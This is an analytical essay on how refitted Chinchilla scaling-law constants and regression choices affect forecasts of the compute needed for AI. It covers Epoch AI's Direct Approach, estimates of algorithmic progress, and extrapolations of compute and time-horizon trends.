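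The same partial cancellation happens in compute, with much larger numbers. Changing only the floor in the published law, to the 240-run value, halves the distance between the floor and a loss of 1.95. Compute depends on that distance through the exponent 1/a, which is about 6.5, so it rises by a factor of 70. The refit's other constants then divide it by 12, so the net increase is sixfold. With the 245-run floor, the compute is multiplied by about 12,000 and then divided by about 140. That floor is only 0.06 nats below the target, so even rounding it to 1.89 matters. Floors between 1.885 and 1.895 all round to 1.89, but they give compute from 1.4 to 3.4 × 10^25 FLOP.

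A developer planning the next run can avoid most of the disagreement between the three laws by starting from the measured loss of the last run. Suppose a run at 10^25 FLOP has already finished. For a run at 10^26 FLOP with the same recipe, the developer needs to predict only the improvement, which the three laws put at 0.043, 0.032 and 0.025 nats. These predictions differ by at most 0.018 nats, compared with 0.14 for predictions of the total loss. The choice of fit still matters for deciding whether the improvement is worth the money, since the published law predicts 1.7 times as much improvement as the 245-run law.

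### The Direct Approach

The best-known forecast that solves for compute is Epoch AI's Direct Approach, which Barnett and Besiroglu (2023) proposed in *Scaling transformative autoregressive models*. It aims to bound the compute needed for transformative AI, meaning AI whose wide use would change the world about as much as the industrial revolution did. Its central assumption is that a model whose output experts cannot tell from human work must be at least as competent as the humans. This gives an upper bound, because a model could be competent without imitating anyone.

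The method links loss to detection. A model's loss on human text equals the entropy of the text, which no model can remove, plus the average evidence per token that the text did not come from the model. If the fitted floor E equals the entropy, that evidence is L − E. An ideal judge who starts at even odds can stop at 90% confidence once the evidence reaches ln 9, or 2.2 nats, in either direction. Because the judge stops at the wrong answer one time in ten, the average evidence at stopping is 0.8 × 2.2 = 1.76 nats, and the judge needs

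k = 1.76/(L − E)

tokens on average. People are slower than an ideal judge, so Barnett and Besiroglu multiply k by a slowdown factor. The forecaster then chooses how much text a model must produce before an expert can expose it, solves for L − E, and uses the scaling law to find the compute.

With a slowdown of 53, a person would need about 420 tokens to identify Chinchilla's text under the published scaling law and about 600 under the 240-run refit.

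Epoch AI later built a forecasting model on this method, with settings from an internal poll. The median slowdown is 53. The required length has an 80% interval from 2,000 to 222,000 tokens, with a logarithmic midpoint near 21,000. With a slowdown of 53 and a length of 21,000 tokens, L − E has to fall to 0.0044 nats. That takes 6 × 10^34 FLOP with the published constants, 3 × 10^32 with the 240-run refit and 10^31 with the 245-run refit.

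The refits therefore lower the forecast, by factors of about 200 and 5,000, although they raised the compute for a fixed loss of 1.95. The Direct Approach's target is relative to the floor, so E drops out of the formula. A higher floor means existing models are already closer to the entropy of text, and a larger exponent means the remaining gap closes faster. Keeping text convincing for ten times as long takes 2.9 million times the compute under the published law, 400,000 times under the 240-run law and 130,000 times under the 245-run law.

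Epoch AI's model reduces these differences somewhat. Because the method gives an upper bound, the model shrinks each requirement's distance from 10^25 FLOP to five sevenths on a logarithmic scale, which cuts the gap between the published law and the 240-run refit from 2.3 decades to 1.7. The model also assumes that algorithms and spending improve the available compute by at least 0.6 decades a year at first, so this gap is worth up to about three years while those trends last. With the published law, the model gave a 57% probability of transformative AI by 2030 and a median of 2029. Its last listed update is from March 2024, just before the refit appeared. (The page also prints A as 306, where DeepMind had 406. This is probably a misprint, but if the code used it, the required compute would be about 2.3 times too low.)

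The model represents uncertainty in the scaling law by drawing α and β independently, each with a standard deviation of 0.05, and drawing A and B separately. The resulting combinations don't match any fit. Raising β from 0.28 to 0.33 without changing B cuts the data term at 100 billion tokens from 0.34 nats to 0.10, and lowering β to 0.23 raises the term to 1.2. Both results are inconsistent with DeepMind's runs. Refitting the law to resampled runs and drawing whole sets of constants from those fits would keep every draw consistent with the data.

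The floor has dropped out of the formula, but the method still needs the fitted floor to equal the entropy of human text to within less than 0.0044 nats. The standard error of the floor from the 240-run fit is 0.03 nats. If the fitted floor were just 0.01 nats above the true entropy, and the law were otherwise right, a person with a slowdown of 53 could identify the model's text within about 9,300 tokens, and no amount of compute would produce 21,000 convincing tokens. This would happen if the floor partly reflected the limits of the transformer as well as the entropy of the text.

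### Algorithmic progress as compute saved

Forecasters also need to know how fast algorithms improve. The usual measure is the reduction in compute needed to reach the same performance. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, estimated it from 231 published models evaluated on three standard collections of text between 2012 and 2023. They fitted a Chinchilla-type law in which parameters and data become more effective each year:

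L = (A/N^α)·e^(−α_y·t) + (B/D^β)·e^(−β_y·t)

Here t is the publication date in years, and the law has no floor. One year of progress lowers the data term as much as multiplying D by e^(β_y/β) would, and the same holds for the size term. The rate of progress is a ratio of two fitted coefficients, so an error in the exponent matters as much as an error in the trend. They compared about 90 versions of the law by predicting each model from the others, and chose one in which the required compute halves every 8.4 months.

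| Version of the fit | Halving time (months) | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Preferred version | 8.4 | 4.5 to 14.3 |
| With a fitted floor | 8.8 | 4.2 to 18.7 |
| Allowing correlated errors within a paper | 8.1 | 2.9 to 13.8 |
| Adjusting for vocabulary size | 8.0 | 4.0 to 17.1 |
| Counting repeated tokens, dropping models with unknown repeats | 3.5 | 1.4 to 20.9 |
| Ten best versions combined | 7.8 | 1.5 to 17.6 |

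The central estimate changes little across different treatments of the noise and the floor. It moves most when the definition of D changes and about 90 models drop out. But the intervals are wide. Over three years, a halving time of 8.4 months cuts the required compute by a factor of 20, while the ends of the preferred interval give factors of 6 and 260.

The test with a floor is only weak evidence that omitting the floor is harmless, because the fitted floor was close to zero. The slopes give a better argument. On logarithmic axes, leaving out a floor multiplies every slope of the loss by roughly the reducible share of the loss, so β and β_y shrink together and their ratio stays about the same. A scaling exponent from this regression would be badly wrong, but the rate of progress need not be, because it depends on that ratio.

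Whitfill (2025), in *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress*, identified an error that does not cancel. Developers differ in the quality of their algorithms and choose how much data to use after seeing how well their algorithms work. Let ε be a developer's advantage over the average for that date, c its covariance with ln D, and V the variance of ln D after removing the trend over time. Looking at the data term alone, Whitfill derives that with many models the fitted exponent is

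β(1 + c/V)

If developers with better algorithms use less data, c is negative, the estimated exponent is too small, and the regression overstates progress. If they use more data, it understates progress. Whitfill gives plausible arguments for both cases. In his simulations with true progress of 45% a year, the estimate was 93% with a correlation of −0.5 and 16.5% with a correlation of +0.5.

Random error in the recorded data size has the same effect as a negative c, because a record that is too high makes a model look inefficient for its data. Suppose recorded sizes are wrong by 0.3 decades, true sizes at any given date vary by one decade, and data grow 2.7-fold a year. The fitted exponent is then 8% too low, and the fit attributes some of the improvement from data to the date instead. True progress of 65% a year would appear as 89%. This is a rare case where an errors-in-variables correction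 could noticeably change a forecast.

Whitfill compares the exponent of about 0.04 from the published models with 0.37 from controlled runs and suggests, as a first pass, that progress could be overstated ninefold. That estimate is too high if much of the gap between the exponents comes from the missing floor, since β_y would shrink as well. Ho and colleagues attribute the gap to the range of model sizes in their data. Neither explanation has been tested directly.

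In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, Ho and colleagues avoided comparing developers by estimating the effect of compute within families of models that share a recipe. They assumed a model's capability score is k·ln C + b, where C is compute and b measures the quality of the algorithms. If b rises by Δb in a year, the compute needed for a given score falls by a factor of e^(Δb/k). An average k of 0.168 and a Δb of 0.297 give a factor of about six a year. The data covered only three families, all from Meta, with four models in each.

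| Family | k | Annual saving | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA | 0.18 | 5× | 2× to 10× |
| LLaMA 2 | 0.20 | 4× | 1× to 10× |
| LLaMA 3.1 | 0.12 | 20× | 7× to 50× |

A smaller slope k raises the annual saving both directly and by raising Δb, because it attributes more of the improvement to algorithms. If frontier scores rise by 0.55 a year, lowering k by 10% raises the annual saving from about 6× to about 8×. Treating LLaMA 3.1 as an outlier would lower the saving to about 4×. The researchers were suspicious of that family's estimate but kept it because they had no strong reason to exclude it. With four models per family, no robust estimator could determine whether it was an outlier.

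The most extreme sensitivity appears in an attempt to reconstruct the history of algorithmic progress from experiments. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) trained small transformers and LSTMs, the recurrent networks that many language models used before the transformer. They set the loss floor at 1.9 and fitted a power law to the best runs at each level of compute. The exponents were 0.093 for transformers and 0.067 for LSTMs, with 95% intervals no wider than ±0.001. The transformer's larger exponent means that its advantage grows with scale. They extended the two lines to 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP, a typical amount of training compute for 2023, added estimates for other innovations, and obtained a total compute saving of 3,360×.

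The published constants give a reducible loss of about 0.76 nats for a transformer trained with 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP. An LSTM would need about 5 × 10^25 FLOP to match it. The LSTMs in the experiment used at most roughly 10^17 FLOP, so this extrapolates their compute by a factor of about 5 × 10^8.

Gundlach and colleagues varied the gap between the two architectures' exponents by 25% in each direction. If the LSTM's loss is held fixed at 10^16 FLOP, which lies within their data, the total saving ranges from 485× to 35,860×. Changing the exponent without adjusting the height of the curve gives 17× to 2.16 million×. The narrower range is the meaningful one, because the wider one includes laws that miss the measured runs. Even the narrower range comes from changing the gap by 0.0065, many times the regression's error bar. The researchers expect tuning to matter more than the fit, and they say that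 better-tuned LSTMs might scale better. The assumed floor hardly matters, because both architectures share it and it cancels from the comparison.

One part of the total from Gundlach's group depends directly on the Chinchilla constants. They used the rounded published law to estimate the gain from switching from Kaplan's rule for splitting compute to DeepMind's, and found 3.7× at 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP. The same calculation gives 2.4× with the 240-run constants and 1.9× with the 245-run constants. At 10^25 FLOP the three figures are 46×, 17× and 8×. Using either of the other two sets of constants would not change the total, because the group measured the overall gain from LSTMs to well-proportioned transformers separately. It would attribute less of that gain to the new rule and more to the new architecture.

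### Trends over time

Other forecasts skip the scaling law and extend a trend in time, such as the growth of training compute or of METR's time horizons. Here the input is a date. Release dates are practically exact, so an error in a model's estimated compute is an error in the *outcome*. If y is the logarithm of estimated compute, t is the date and e is the error in the estimate, the fitted slope is the true growth rate plus

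cov(t, e)/var(t)

This extra term is zero if the errors are unrelated to the date. Errors of a factor of four in compute would flatten a line of loss against compute, but they only add scatter to a line of compute against date. With 30 models spread over eight years and typical errors of that size (0.61 decades, or a 90% range of ten times either way), a fit to a true growth rate of 4.1× a year would give between about 3.7× and 4.6× about two-thirds of the time.

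The advantage disappears if the analyst regresses date on compute to predict when a threshold will be crossed. The noisy variable is then the input, which multiplies the slope by R². With an R² of 0.8, a threshold five years beyond the middle of the data would appear to be only four years beyond it. Fitting compute against date and solving the line for the date avoids this.

Errors that change over time bias the slope. Developers now disclose less than they used to, so compute estimates for recent models rely more on rumour. If rumours overstate compute by a factor that grows to two over eight years, the estimated annual growth factor will be about 9% too high. A correction for random error would not remove this bias, because the overstatement grows with time.

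The choice of models has a larger effect. Epoch AI's *AI scaling* lists a database of more than 3,700 models, updated in November 2026, and every trend line uses some subset. Suppose that typical compute grows 4.1× a year, that models at any one date vary by 0.5 decades, and that the number of models released each year rises from 10 to 100 over five years. The largest of 100 models is usually further above the average than the largest of 10, so the compute of each year's largest model grows about 5.1× a year. That faster rate correctly describes the frontier if the variation between models is real, but if the variation comes from errors in the estimates, the extra growth is an artefact of selecting the models with the largest overestimates. Gundlach and colleagues use the rate of 4.1× for notable models and point out that a line through only the best performer at each date is steeper.

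Time horizons raise the same issues. The usual forecast fits a line to the logarithm of the horizon (the task length that a system completes half the time) against release date. Ho and colleagues tied their capability scores to these horizons with a second regression, in which the horizon is proportional to e^(3.69 × score). Scores of models that set a new record at release rose by 0.55 a year, with a 95% interval of 0.45 to 0.67, so horizons double about every four months. (Their text says five months and a footnote says four; the formula gives 4.1.)

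The date in this forecast is exact, but the capability score, which is the input of the second regression, is an estimate. If the R² of 0.85 describes the models used in the fit, correcting for error in the score could raise the slope from 3.69 to at most 4.34, which would shorten the doubling time from 4.1 months to 3.5. That is within the range of 3.4 to 5.0 months already implied by the interval for the rise in scores.

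Changes of trend matter more than either. When Ho and colleagues allowed one bend in the line, the fit placed it in spring 2024. The slope was 0.35 a year before the bend and 0.69 after, which their formula converts to doubling times of 6.4 and 3.3 months. If the newer slope held, a forecaster who extended the older one would underestimate horizons by a factor of about 3.5 after one year and 12 after two. In METR's data, the doubling time also appears to have fallen in 2024, from seven months to four.

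Robust regression can make this mistake worse because it discounts points far from the majority, and the first models after a change are few and lie above the old line. It is also easy to detect a change that did not happen. The method that Ho and colleagues used to detect accelerations raised a false alarm 38% of the time on average in simulated data with no change of trend. The acceleration in the real data, a factor of 1.95, was just below their threshold of two. Choosing whether to extend the old line or the new one requires a judgement about what caused the change, such as the arrival of reasoning models, and a rule for weighting residuals cannot provide that judgement.

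### When other uncertainties are larger

The effect of refitting may seem minor next to the other uncertainties in these forecasts. In the Direct Approach, the poll's uncertainty about the required length of text and the slowdown gives the target for L − E a standard deviation of about 1.07 decades. Dividing by the published exponent converts this to about seven decades of compute, while moving from the published constants to the refits changes the compute by 2.3 or 3.7 decades. Barnett and Besiroglu wrote that the required length may be a larger uncertainty than the law. The law also leaves out some developments entirely. Gundlach and colleagues cite an estimate that the move to reasoning models was equivalent to a tenfold increase in pretraining compute, and a line fitted to the losses of pretraining runs could not have predicted that.

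The objection is right about the Direct Approach as a forecast of dates. If the requirement could be 10^28 or 10^42 FLOP, it helps little to know that a better fit moves the central estimate from 10^35 to 10^32. The objection is weaker for a developer who wants to know how much compute a loss of 1.95 requires. That estimate doesn't depend on an uncertain judge or text length, and the choice of fit changes it from 2.5 × 10^23 to 2.2 × 10^25 FLOP. The objection is also weaker for the comparison of LSTMs and transformers, where the extrapolated exponents produce most of the estimated gain, so their error is the main uncertainty in the result.

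The uncertainties are not separate either, because the exponent divides every other uncertainty about the target. The poll's uncertainty of 1.07 orders of magnitude becomes 7 orders of magnitude of compute with the published law, 6 with the 240-run refit and 5.5 with the 245-run refit. Forecasts that use the same constants also share their errors. The published Chinchilla constants underestimate the compute needed to reach a fixed loss and overestimate the compute needed to produce indistinguishable text. Averaging the two forecasts would not have revealed that both errors came from the same constants. Refitting takes a few minutes of computer time, whereas measuring how well experts detect machine-written text takes an experiment with human judges, which Barnett and Besiroglu proposed in the same report.
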